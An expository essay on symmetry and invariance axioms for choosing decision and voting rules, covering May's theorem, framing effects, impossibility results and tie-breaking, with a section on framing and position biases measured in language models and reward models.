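# Symmetry and invariance requirements as axioms for choosing decision rules

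## What an invariance requirement is and how it selects a rule

A decision rule takes a description of a decision problem and returns a choice. An aggregation rule takes several people's preferences and returns one preference, or one winner, for the whole group. Many rules of both kinds are possible, so economists, voting theorists and decision theorists often narrow the field by listing changes to the input that shouldn't affect the result, then asking which rules give the same result under all of them. One such change is renaming the voters. Adding an option that nobody picks and letting a year go by are more disputed examples. Builders of AI systems need both kinds of rule, because an AI agent has to make choices and a training method that learns from many people's judgements has to combine them.

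A *preference* is a ranking of options, possibly with ties. A *utility* is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its *expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. A *profile* is the list of all voters' preferences that an aggregation rule takes as input.

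Maximizing expected utility is a decision rule. Suppose a traveller gives utility 10 to arriving early, 6 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The train always arrives on time, while the bus is early half the time and late the other half. The bus has an expected utility of 5 and the train 6, so the rule selects the train. Simple majority is an aggregation rule. If Kim and Lee want their town to build a library and Mo wants a swimming pool, simple majority selects the library.

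### Invariance and equivariance

A rule f with input x is *invariant* under a change g to the input if f(gx) = f(x), meaning that the change doesn't affect the output. It is *equivariant* under g if f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that relabelling the input relabels the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

The three-voter ballot, in which Kim and Lee want the library and Mo wants the pool, shows both invariance and equivariance. If g exchanges Kim's ballot with Mo's, then Kim wants the pool, and Lee and Mo want the library. Majority still returns the library, so it is invariant under this exchange. If g instead exchanges the names of the two options on the original ballot, then Kim and Lee want the pool, and Mo wants the library. Majority now returns the pool. Its output is renamed in the same way as the ballots, so it is equivariant under this exchange.

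Voting theorists call invariance under exchanges of ballots *anonymity*, and equivariance under renaming of options *neutrality*. The rule "do whatever Kim wants" is neutral but fails anonymity, because it returns the library before the exchange of ballots and the pool after it. The rule "build the library unless all three want the pool" is anonymous, since it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, but it fails neutrality, because the library wins both before and after the two options trade names. Anonymity and neutrality need different formulas because the output of an election contains the name of an option but no voter's name. When g relabels nothing in the output, equivariance becomes invariance.

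In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) assumes only that relabelling is a group action. This means that a relabelling that keeps every label the same must change nothing, and two relabellings in a row must have the same effect as the single relabelling that combines them. Because the theory requires no other structure, the same definition covers ballots, chess results and diagrams of networks.

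An invariance requirement selects among rules by restricting what a rule may depend on. When three voters choose between a library and a pool, the rules that remain can be counted. Each voter can favour the library, favour the pool or be indifferent, which makes 27 profiles. A rule assigns one of three results (library, pool or tie) to each profile, so there are 3²⁷ rules, about 7.6 trillion. An anonymous rule can depend only on how many ballots of each type there are, so it assigns results to 10 tallies instead of 27 profiles, which leaves 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. Neutrality requires that swapping the library and the pool on every ballot also swaps them in the result. This forces a tie on the two tallies that the swap leaves unchanged (everyone indifferent, or one voter each way and one indifferent). The swap matches the other eight tallies into four pairs, and the result for one member of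 a pair determines the result for the other, which leaves 3⁴, or 81, rules.

One of the 81 rules returns a tie whatever anyone wants. No further invariance requirement could remove it, because its output stays the same however the input changes. So any list of axioms meant to single out a sensible rule has to include at least one about changes that *should* affect the output.

### Kinds of change

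The proposed requirements fall into a few families, according to what changes.

*Relabelling* exchanges the names of voters or options, as above, or of *states*, the different ways an uncertain matter could turn out. If someone knows only that a token has one red face and one blue face, her problem looks the same when the colours are swapped. A rule that is equivariant under that swap must leave her indifferent between a bet on red and the same bet on blue.

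*Irrelevance* requirements concern parts of the problem that supposedly have no bearing on the answer, such as other options or branches that did not occur. A diner who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad because the waiter mentions a pie she doesn't want. A patient whose test came back clear should choose between two exercise plans in the same way, whatever surgery the hospital would have offered after a bad result. These requirements fit the formula f(gx) = f(x) a little awkwardly because a transformation such as "remove an option that the rule did not choose" depends on what the rule does, unlike an exchange of names.

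*Rescaling* changes the units of utility. If we multiply the traveller's utilities by ten and add three, they become 103, 63 and 3. The bus now has an expected utility of 53 and the train 63, so the train still ranks higher. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) states the general fact that the choices of someone who maximizes expected utility determine the utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

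Some invariance requirements involve *shifting in time*, or moving dates. Suppose someone today prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. One requirement is that a year from now she still prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, counting from that day. Another is that today she also prefer 110 dollars tomorrow to 100 dollars now. A person can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

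### Reasons for imposing one

People defend these requirements on four quite different grounds, and how much a violation should worry anyone depends on which ground is in play.

Sometimes the two inputs describe the same situation, so the change is merely verbal. This is a nearly decisive reason to require the same choice for both, since nothing real has changed that could justify a different one. The disputes are about which changes are merely verbal. Rescaling the traveller's utilities is merely verbal if utility only records her choices. But if her utility measures how much she stands to gain, and a planner means to add it to somebody else's, multiplying hers alone by ten is a substantive change. Exchanging Kim's ballot with Mo's is also substantive, because Kim wanting the library and Mo the pool is a different situation from Kim wanting the pool and Mo the library.

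Anonymity therefore needs a different defence, usually fairness. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, connect anonymity with voting equality among citizens, one of five criteria that the political theorist Robert Dahl set for democratic decision-making. This moral reason can be very strong, but it applies only to some groups. Shareholders vote in proportion to their holdings, and few people think this is unfair to the owner of a single share. The fairness defence of neutrality is limited in the same way. An electorate owes two candidates for a post equal treatment, but it is much less clear that it owes the same to a proposed constitutional amendment, and many constitutions require a supermajority for change.

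A third ground is that some violators can be led into a certain loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each move to something it prefers. Starting from A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up where it started but three cents poorer. This reason appeals to self-interest, and its force depends on whether someone is able to offer the trades and whether the agent keeps accepting them without noticing the pattern. An AI agent that deals with thousands of strangers will meet would-be exploiters more often than most people do.

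Finally, a requirement may just make the rule simpler. If a hundred voters can each choose one of two options or abstain, an anonymous rule has to handle 5,151 tallies, while an unrestricted rule has to handle a 48-digit number of profiles. That is a good reason for a modeller to assume anonymity, but not a reason to think that a rule without it makes mistakes.

One axiom can rest on several of these grounds. People can easily defend it on a weak one and then enforce it as though the change were only in the wording.

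### May's theorem

The standard example of axioms selecting a rule is a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), he proved that when there are two options, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions.

In the notation that Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, uses to set out the result, each voter's ballot is 1 for the library, −1 for the pool or 0 for indifference. The rule f turns the ballots D₁, …, Dₙ into 1, −1 or 0, with 0 for a tie. N(1) is the number of ballots for the library and N(−1) the number for the pool. The conditions are these:

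- **Anonymity.** f(D₁, …, Dₙ) keeps the same value however one reorders the ballots. May himself, as Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, point out, noted that the more usual label was "equality".
- **Neutrality.** f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ). Flip every ballot and the result flips.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If the result is a tie or the library, and one voter moves towards the library while nobody else moves, the result is the library. So a single voter's move is enough to break a tie.

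May had a fourth condition, decisiveness, which requires exactly one result for every profile (a tie counts as a result). Later writers usually drop it because a mathematical function already has that property, as Li (2022) explains in *Formalizing May's Theorem*.

Simple majority clearly meets the conditions, and the more interesting claim is that no other rule does. Anonymity means the outcome can depend only on the tally.

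Suppose first that N(1) = N(−1) and that the rule returns the library. If we flip every ballot, the rule must return the pool, by neutrality. But the flip only exchanges two equal numbers, so the tally is unchanged and the rule must still return the library, by anonymity, which is a contradiction. Supposing that the rule returns the pool leads to the same contradiction, so equal numbers produce a tie.

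Now suppose the library leads by one vote. Take one of its supporters and make her indifferent. The numbers are equal, so the result is a tie. Give her back her original ballot: one voter has moved towards the library, starting from a tie, and positive responsiveness makes the library the winner. A lead of two is one more such step from a lead of one, and the argument climbs in this way to a lead of any size. If the pool leads instead, flip every ballot, apply what the argument has just proved, and use neutrality to flip the result back. The rule agrees with simple majority on every profile. (In the three-voter count, this is the step that takes 81 rules down to one.)

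Li put the theorem into Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. A rule could disagree with majority on some profile in six ways. Li's version uses neutrality to eliminate three of them at the start, because each is a mirror image of one of the other three.

The word "independent" in May's title means that no condition follows from the rest. Hansen gives a rule that breaks each one alone:

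| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority, with one particular voter's ballot counting twice | Anonymity |
| The library needs more than twice the pool's votes to win, ties at exactly twice, and loses below that | Neutrality |
| An option wins only if every voter favours it, and anything else is a tie | Positive responsiveness |

When Kim and Lee vote for the library and Mo, who has the double vote, votes for the pool, majority rule selects the library. The other three rules all return a tie, each for a different reason.

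May's conditions select a single rule only when there are two options. May thought that the group's preferences between pairs would settle larger choices as well. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, as Hansen recounts, that this works only if the pairwise preferences are transitive, meaning that a group which prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If the group picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {z, x}, these preferences don't determine a choice from {x, y, z}. Arrow added that with more than two options many methods satisfy all of May's conditions, including plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and adding up ranks. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) singles out one rule for three options, Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

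### What characterization and impossibility theorems establish

May's result is a *characterization theorem*, a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. Gilboa and colleagues stress that such a theorem shows two descriptions to be equivalent and adds no facts about what they describe. In their example from individual choice, a person's choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function, roughly speaking, if and only if her preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive. If 78 per cent of the people in a data set choose in line with utility maximization, then 78 per cent choose in line with the axioms, and proving the theorem does not change that percentage.

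An equivalence between a set of axioms and a rule can still change someone's mind about the rule. Gilboa and colleagues call axioms rhetorical devices, meaning arguments that a person would accept on reflection and use again herself. Advice to maximize a function sounds bizarre to someone whose feelings are at stake, but she will probably agree that her preferences should be transitive. However, someone who is sure that the rule is wrong can use the same theorem to conclude that one of the axioms is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues also concede that an effective axiomatization resembles a framing effect, since a rule can look unreasonable in one form and compelling in an equivalent one. That is a slight weakness of the method. A person who accepts the axioms and rejects the rule is being inconsistent, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two judgments she should keep.

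Different lists of axioms can single out the same rule. Dasgupta and Maskin single out majority rule without using positive responsiveness. They take five standard properties, including anonymity and neutrality, and show that majority rule satisfies all five over a larger class of possible preferences than essentially any other voting rule. Doubting one of May's conditions is therefore not enough to rule out majority rule.

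An *impossibility theorem* is a proof that no rule satisfies a given list of requirements. Arrow's theorem on ranking three or more options is the famous example, but May's proof contains a smaller one. When Kim wants the library, Mo wants the pool and Lee is indifferent, anonymity and neutrality alone force a tie. A *resolute* rule always returns exactly one option, so no rule for these three voters is anonymous, neutral and resolute.

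Adding one requirement to a list that majority rule satisfies was enough to produce an impossibility. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, argues that we should expect possibility and impossibility to be this close. A theorist who wants a single rule adds axioms until only one candidate survives, and a further axiom which that candidate fails leaves none. A full characterization must therefore lie "next door to an impossibility". Sen concludes that nearby impossibility results are no sign that collective choice is hopeless, and that the real question is how reasonable the axioms are.

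Feys similarly warns against reading "no good way" as "no way". People break ties and run elections every day using rules that fail some axiom on the list. These theorems prove only that at least one requirement must be given up, so Feys's further claim that they identify exactly which one is too strong. In the case of Kim, Lee and Mo, one could drop resoluteness and accept ties, drop anonymity and give Kim a casting vote, or drop neutrality and let the pool win ties because it is cheaper. Choosing among these takes a judgement about fairness and convenience that is not part of the proof.

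Even anonymity, which looks harmless as an axiom, can be challenged. Bartholdi and colleagues describe nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 back policy A and voters 6 to 9 back policy B, so A wins the first two counties and therefore the final vote. If voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots, B wins the last two counties and the final vote, although A still has five votes to B's four. The rule therefore fails anonymity, yet no voter has a privileged position, because the counties are interchangeable and so are the voters within each county. Bartholdi and colleagues conclude that equal treatment of voters does not require May's anonymity condition. A defender of anonymity can reply that a minority of four has beaten a majority of five because of where people live. Both sides accept May's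 theorem but disagree about what it means to treat voters equally.

Sen makes a similar complaint about the strong form of neutrality, under which a rule may use only the votes for and against each state of affairs, and no information about what the state of affairs is like. He calls the word "a somewhat flattering name for what is after all only an informational restriction". If two proposals attract the same pattern of votes, a neutral rule has to treat them alike, even if one would leave incomes far more unequal.

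## The same problem described differently

*Description invariance* requires an agent to make the same choice whenever it has the same options, however they are described. In symbols, f(gx) = f(x) for every g that changes only the wording. Logicians call the property *extensionality*, and Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, calls it a part of rationality "so elementary that we hardly notice it". Arrow's example is a shopper whose income doubles on the day that all prices double. She can afford exactly the same baskets as before, so economists assume that she buys the same one, even though every number in the description has changed.

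### Framing experiments

People often violate the requirement. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
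|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. No student saw both versions, but 72 per cent of the first group took the certain option and 78 per cent of the second took the gamble. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

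Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life makes less difference than the one before. If the reference point is that everyone dies, saving 200 people seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option looks better. If the reference point is that everyone lives, 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better.

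Experts are also swayed by how a problem is described. Arrow reports a study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues in which physicians compared surgery with radiation for cancer. Surgery was preferred by 84 per cent when the figures gave the chances of surviving, but by 50 per cent when they gave the chances of dying. Each chance of dying was 1 minus the matching chance of surviving.

Framing can also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of 240 dollars and a 25 per cent chance of winning 1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of 750 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 1,000. Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 760. Only 3 per cent took the opposite pair, which is ten dollars better in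 either case, with a 25 per cent chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75 per cent chance of losing 750. When another 86 people saw the two combined gambles side by side, all chose the better one.

### When two outcomes are the same

Description invariance rules nothing out until someone specifies which descriptions are of the same thing. A defender of the agent that lost three cents trading around a cycle of A, B and C can say that getting A after turning down B is a different outcome from getting A after turning down C. That makes six outcomes instead of three, and the agent has compared them only in three separate pairs, so its preferences no longer form a cycle. The same move can make any pattern of choices consistent, because no two choices happen in exactly the same circumstances. A student who switches in the disease problem could say that "200 survivors, described as saved" and "200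 survivors, described as what's left after 400 deaths" are two different outcomes.

Sometimes the finer division is correct, though. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences look cyclic, but staying at home to avoid a mountain and staying at home to avoid a museum seem to be different options.

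Broome counts two outcomes as different if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. If Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, then staying at home when it is cowardly and staying at home when it isn't are different outcomes, and his preferences don't form a cycle. The student can't use this defence, since it's hard to see what could make it reasonable to prefer 200 survivors described one way to the same 200 described another way.

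A requirement that looked purely formal now depends on a view about which preferences are reasonable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) objects that decision theory can't supply such a view, because it assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent and so can't judge whether that description is legitimate. On this account, Maurice's own concerns determine how many outcomes there are. That seems right about Maurice, but it also means that an agent that sincerely cares about wording doesn't violate the requirement. People whose choices follow the wording even though they don't care about it would still violate it, and they presumably include most of the students.

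Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proposes a variant that counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two principles can give different results when someone has a *preferential gap*, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Suppose she can't rank a career in law against one in music, and still can't when the law career pays an extra hundred dollars a year. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer law. If rationality required a gap here, it would permit no preference, so Broome's principle would count the two careers as one outcome. Gustafsson's would count them as two, because rationality would not require indifference.

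The problem with the variant is that it treats a great many things as different, because rationality rarely requires indifference between two things that a person can distinguish. Someone who likes odd-numbered hotel rooms, for example, is eccentric but not irrational. Broome's principle has the same weakness. The more outcomes count as different, the fewer choices can conflict. Gustafsson concedes that using his principle to distinguish states of the world would probably increase their number enormously.

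Much of this dispute matters less for an AI agent that chooses on behalf of a person or group, its *principal*, because the outcomes that count are the principal's. Almost no traveller would care whether her flight was option A or option C on a list that only the agent saw.

### Order, labels and wording in language models

Language models are easier to test than people because a tester can give the same model both versions of a question thousands of times, and the model has no memory of the other version.

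Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems built like the disease problem, each in a gain version and a loss version. None of the models was near the frontier by then, and they answered without reasoning first. All six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). The difference among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 50 points. In other runs, the models could first read up to four cards about the options, on matters such as cost and timing. GPT-4.1's difference fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so part of any fall may have occurred because the cards gave the models a reason to choose the safe option.

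*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic test, in which models give advice. Its 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims state each probability either as the chance of a good result (the gain wording) or as the chance of missing it (the loss wording). Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Chance explains little of this, since in a follow-up with three of the models, answers to an identical prompt differed about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent across the two wordings.

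Reasoning helps in some settings. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that reasoning models hardly responded to order or framing in lottery choices, while conversational models responded to framing more than people did. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats the general comparison with people as unsettled. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models tested in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, still changed its advice in about a third of the cases that Zhang and colleagues gave it. This is probably because a lottery with stated payoffs has a calculable answer, while a question about a medical treatment leaves the patient's goals open.

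The order of the options on a multiple-choice test has even less to do with content. The letter of the answer should be equivariant, meaning that if the right option moves from A to C, the answer should move with it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer at A for every question in a large test of general knowledge, then at B, C and D, and compared the scores. The gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points, even when it was told to think step by step.

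*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested what biases a model's answers by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials. Some versions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Huang also varied which answer came first and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a total bias of 0.91, made up of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last.

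GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had a total of only 0.08 and would have passed an ordinary test that asks the question both ways round. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, regardless of which letter or position represented it. A yes-or-no test can't isolate this pull, because answering "yes" always means giving the affirmative verdict. More reasoning removed most of Sonnet's bias but only about half of Luna's pull.

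Similar faults appear in *reward models*, learned functions that score an AI system's outputs, usually trained on human comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested. Suppressing the internal signals that represent position reduced the bias in many cases but didn't eliminate it. This is worrying because developers use these scores to train other models.

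### Remedies

Averaging over orders is the most direct remedy. For a question with four options, run the model on the original order and on its three cyclic shifts (BCDA, CDAB and DABC), translate each set of probabilities back to the original options, and take the mean:

F(x) = ¼ Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

Here g runs over the four shifts, including the one that moves nothing, and g⁻¹ translates the result back. Shifting the options in x only rearranges the four terms of the sum, so F is exactly equivariant under shifts, however biased f is. But F can still respond to reversing the list, which is not a shift. Covering every order of k options takes k! runs instead of k, as *GYROval* (2026) notes. For four options, that is 24 runs instead of 4. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the remaining sensitivity by comparing averages over the four shifts with averages over the four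 shifts of the reversed list.

| Remedy | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over four orders | Answers that differ between orders, Qwen3-0.6B (Khan and colleagues) | 42% | 19% |
| Average over four orders | The same, Qwen3-1.7B (Khan and colleagues) | 28% | 15% |
| State both probabilities in the prompt | Advice that differs between wordings, three models (Zhang and colleagues) | 34.2% | 6.7% |
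| Tell the model to rely on the underlying probabilities | The same (Zhang and colleagues) | 34.2% | 22.8% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Score gap between positions, DeepSeek-V4 (Li and colleagues) | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |

Averaging also made the two small models more accurate, by 5.3 and 3.8 points. Stating both probabilities worked much better than telling the model to ignore the framing, and it reduced disagreement to about the level seen when an identical prompt is repeated. Step-by-step reasoning is less dependable, since it left GPT-5.2's gap in English at 3.6 points.

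Huang's remedy is to drop the answer format. The model answers in free text, and a second model classifies the decision. Of about 23,000 answers, 97.5 per cent committed to a course of action, and judging models from two families never put the same committed answer on opposite sides.

### Wording that carries information

Some changes of wording also change the meaning. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and a student who reads it that way can consistently choose the certain option under that wording and the gamble under the other. A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence of what concerns them. A patient who writes that her operation has a 40 per cent chance of failing may be more worried about failure than one who writes that it has a 60 per cent chance of working, and an adviser could reasonably take account of that. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may sometimes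 vary for good reason when the prompt leaves preferences unstated.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports a clearer case. Under its main prompt, models had to weigh feasibility and conflict resolution as well as ethics when choosing among four responses to a dilemma. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models chose the compromise or reframed responses less often. This shift doesn't violate description invariance, because the two prompts describe different tasks.

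A useful test is whether someone who knew how the description was produced could learn anything from it. The order of three flights is informative if a user listed her favourite first, but not if a computer shuffled them. A model can't always tell which happened, so reading meaning into the order is somewhat excusable. But *GYROval* reports that telling models about the shuffling does not eliminate the bias. The instruction to rely on the underlying probabilities also left a good deal of framing sensitivity. So it's unlikely that models are just drawing sensible inferences from the wording.

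### Objections to requiring it of AI agents

Hardly anyone would defend an agent that books a different flight because the list arrived in a different order. Such an agent also gives whoever writes the list control over the choice, so a seller has good reason to learn which position wins. A model should reproduce framing effects if its purpose is to imitate people, for instance to predict how voters will answer a survey, but predicting a person's mistakes is a different job from acting for her. If her own choices change with the wording, no agent can be both consistent and faithful to all of them.

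Training for consistency alone has other problems. An adviser can satisfy description invariance perfectly by answering "uncertain" to everything. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments with rewards that it gave itself. Before training, reversing the options flipped its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards in 6.6 per cent. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent.

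Without a limit, description invariance is also too strong, because it would require an agent to recognize every logical equivalence, however hard it is to prove. Consider a ticket that pays 100 dollars if 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. It isn't, so the ticket is worthless, but someone without the time to factor a 21-digit number could sensibly pay a few dollars for it. A weaker requirement is enough for Arrow's medical example, where, as he points out, a trivial calculation turns one version into the other. It is reasonable to require an AI agent to be invariant under rewordings it could recognize as equivalent with little effort, which covers shuffled options, swapped labels and complementary probabilities.

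## Equal treatment of voters and of options

Xia (2022) notes in *Most Equitable Voting Rules* that many theorists regard anonymity and neutrality as "minimal demands" on a fair voting rule. But together they can force a tie, as they did for Kim, Lee and Mo, so they conflict with resoluteness. This conflict follows from a general fact about equivariance that also applies to league tables and to copies of a single AI agent.

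### Symmetric inputs

Suppose that a relabelling g leaves an input x unchanged, so that gx = x. The equivariance formula f(gx) = g f(x) then becomes f(x) = g f(x), so g leaves the output unchanged too. An equivariant rule's output can have more symmetry than its input, but never less. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) concludes that a neural network that is equivariant by design cannot perfectly fit an example whose output is less symmetric than its input.

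The tied case in the proof of May's theorem is an example. If Kim prefers the library and Mo prefers the pool, swapping the options on both ballots and then swapping the two voters' ballots restores the original profile. Neutrality requires the first swap to change the winner from one option to the other, and anonymity requires the second to leave the winner unchanged. The same profile would then have two different winners, so neither option can be the sole winner.

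The *Condorcet cycle* is the same problem with three options. Three voters rank them abc, bca and cab, best first. Rename a as b, b as c and c as a, and the ballots become bca, cab and abc, which are the same three ballots cast by different voters. If the rule elected a, neutrality would make b the winner after the renaming, while anonymity would require a to win again. Electing b or c leads to the same contradiction. Head-to-head votes don't identify a winner either, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

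### What a tie-breaking rule has to add

Feys proves a version of this for rankings of any kind of item. He calls a rule "anonymous" if it is equivariant under renaming of the items, which is neutrality when the items are options in an election. A tie-breaking rule takes standings that contain ties and must return a complete ranking without ties. It may use any further record, such as match results. Feys shows that no equivariant rule can do this if even one possible input has a symmetry that moves one item into another's place.

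Suppose g is such a symmetry and the rule ranks team x above team gx. Since g must leave the ranking unchanged, gx ranks above ggx, ggx ranks above gggx, and so on. There are only finitely many teams, so the chain eventually returns to x. Then x ranks above itself, which is impossible. The same argument in reverse rules out gx ranking above x.

If team a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by one goal, and all three beat d by one goal, then no statistic computed from the league's results can separate the top three. Football competitions break such ties by drawing lots or using some other information from outside the match record.

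If the rule may leave ties in place, the natural choice is to group two items together if and only if some symmetry of the input moves one into the other's place. Feys proves that only this grouping satisfies two axioms, one requiring interchangeable items to stay together and the other requiring all other items to be separated. The theorem is close to a definition, since the first axiom rules out smaller groups and the second rules out larger ones. But the grouping does show whether a tie-breaker has used all the information available.

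Feys's third theorem concerns complete rankings that keep each group together. Every rule that produces them consists of the grouping plus a *completion*, which orders the groups and then the items within each group. He regards the whole completion as arbitrary. The order within a group is arbitrary, but the ballots sometimes determine the order of the groups even when symmetry alone doesn't. In one of his examples, two of the eight voters submit each of the rankings abcd, bacd, abdc and badc. The groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, which allows eight completions, "none more honestly justified than the others". But every voter ranks a and b above c and d, so the four completions that put c and d on top violate the Pareto condition.

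### Which numbers of voters cause trouble

With a fixed number of voters, there may be no symmetric profiles. For example, three voters who each favour one of two options can't split evenly. In 1983, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which numbers of voters and options allow an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule when each voter submits a ranking without ties. However, later writers report his condition in two forms.

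In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020), Xia states that with n voters and m options, such a rule exists if and only if m cannot be written as a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, with repeats allowed. Feys gives the condition as gcd(n, m!) = 1, meaning that no whole number from 2 to m divides n. These conditions disagree when there are two voters and three options. The first allows a rule because 3 is not a sum of 2s, but the second does not because 2 divides the number of voters.

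Unlike the divisor condition, the gcd condition assumes that the rule satisfies Pareto, which for a resolute rule means never electing an option that everyone ranks below some other option. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) derives the gcd formula for such rules. Suppose the two ballots are abc and bac. Swapping a with b leaves the same pair of ballots, so a rule that is anonymous, neutral and resolute has to elect c. Such rules exist, but they violate Pareto because both voters rank c last. If the rule has to return a complete ranking, the gcd condition applies even without Pareto.

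The divisor condition has a short proof. Suppose n voters rank m options, and let G be the number of renamings of the options that leave the tally of ballots unchanged, counting the one that changes nothing. Every other renaming changes every strict ranking, so the ballots come in batches of G, and G divides n. The options form groups of interchangeable options, and the size of each group divides G and hence n. If every group had at least two members, m would be a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. So when m is not such a sum, some option is in a group by itself, and the rule can elect it.

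Conversely, if m is such a sum, we can divide the options into groups of those sizes. Starting from any ranking, we replace each option with the next one in its group, returning to the first after the last, and repeat this until the original ranking comes back. If equal numbers of voters cast each of the resulting rankings, every option has the same standing in the votes as at least one other option. The Condorcet cycle is the case with three voters and a single group of three options.

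For the gcd condition, suppose that a prime p no greater than m divides n. Let p options rotate in this way at the top of the ballots, with the rest below them in a fixed order. Every voter ranks the options outside the rotation below the top p, so the Pareto condition excludes them. If no such prime exists, G must be 1, so no profile is symmetric and the rule can always elect an option that satisfies the Pareto condition.

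| Voters | Options | Anonymous, neutral and resolute | The same, with Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Possible | Possible |
| 7 | 5 | Possible | Possible |
| 2 | 3 | Possible | Impossible |
| 3 | 4 | Possible | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 2 or more | Impossible | Impossible |

Adding a single voter can make the three axioms impossible to satisfy together, so no rule that has to work for every size of electorate satisfies all of them.

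### Ways out

The simplest remedy is to let the rule return a tie. This works if the voters can postpone the decision or carry out half of each option, but often they must choose one.

A coin toss can pick a winner when two options tie. Equivariance then applies to the probabilities of winning, which are one half for each option and stay the same if the options swap names. The rule treats all voters and both options equally before the toss, although the outcome still favours one side. The main drawback is that nobody can check the result by running the rule again unless someone has recorded the random draw.

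Bartholdi and colleagues weaken anonymity. They call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the electorate puts the first in the second's place without changing the result, however people vote. A rule that lets a committee's chair decide alone isn't equitable, because putting another member in the chair's place can change the result. Voting by counties of equal size is equitable, although it isn't anonymous.

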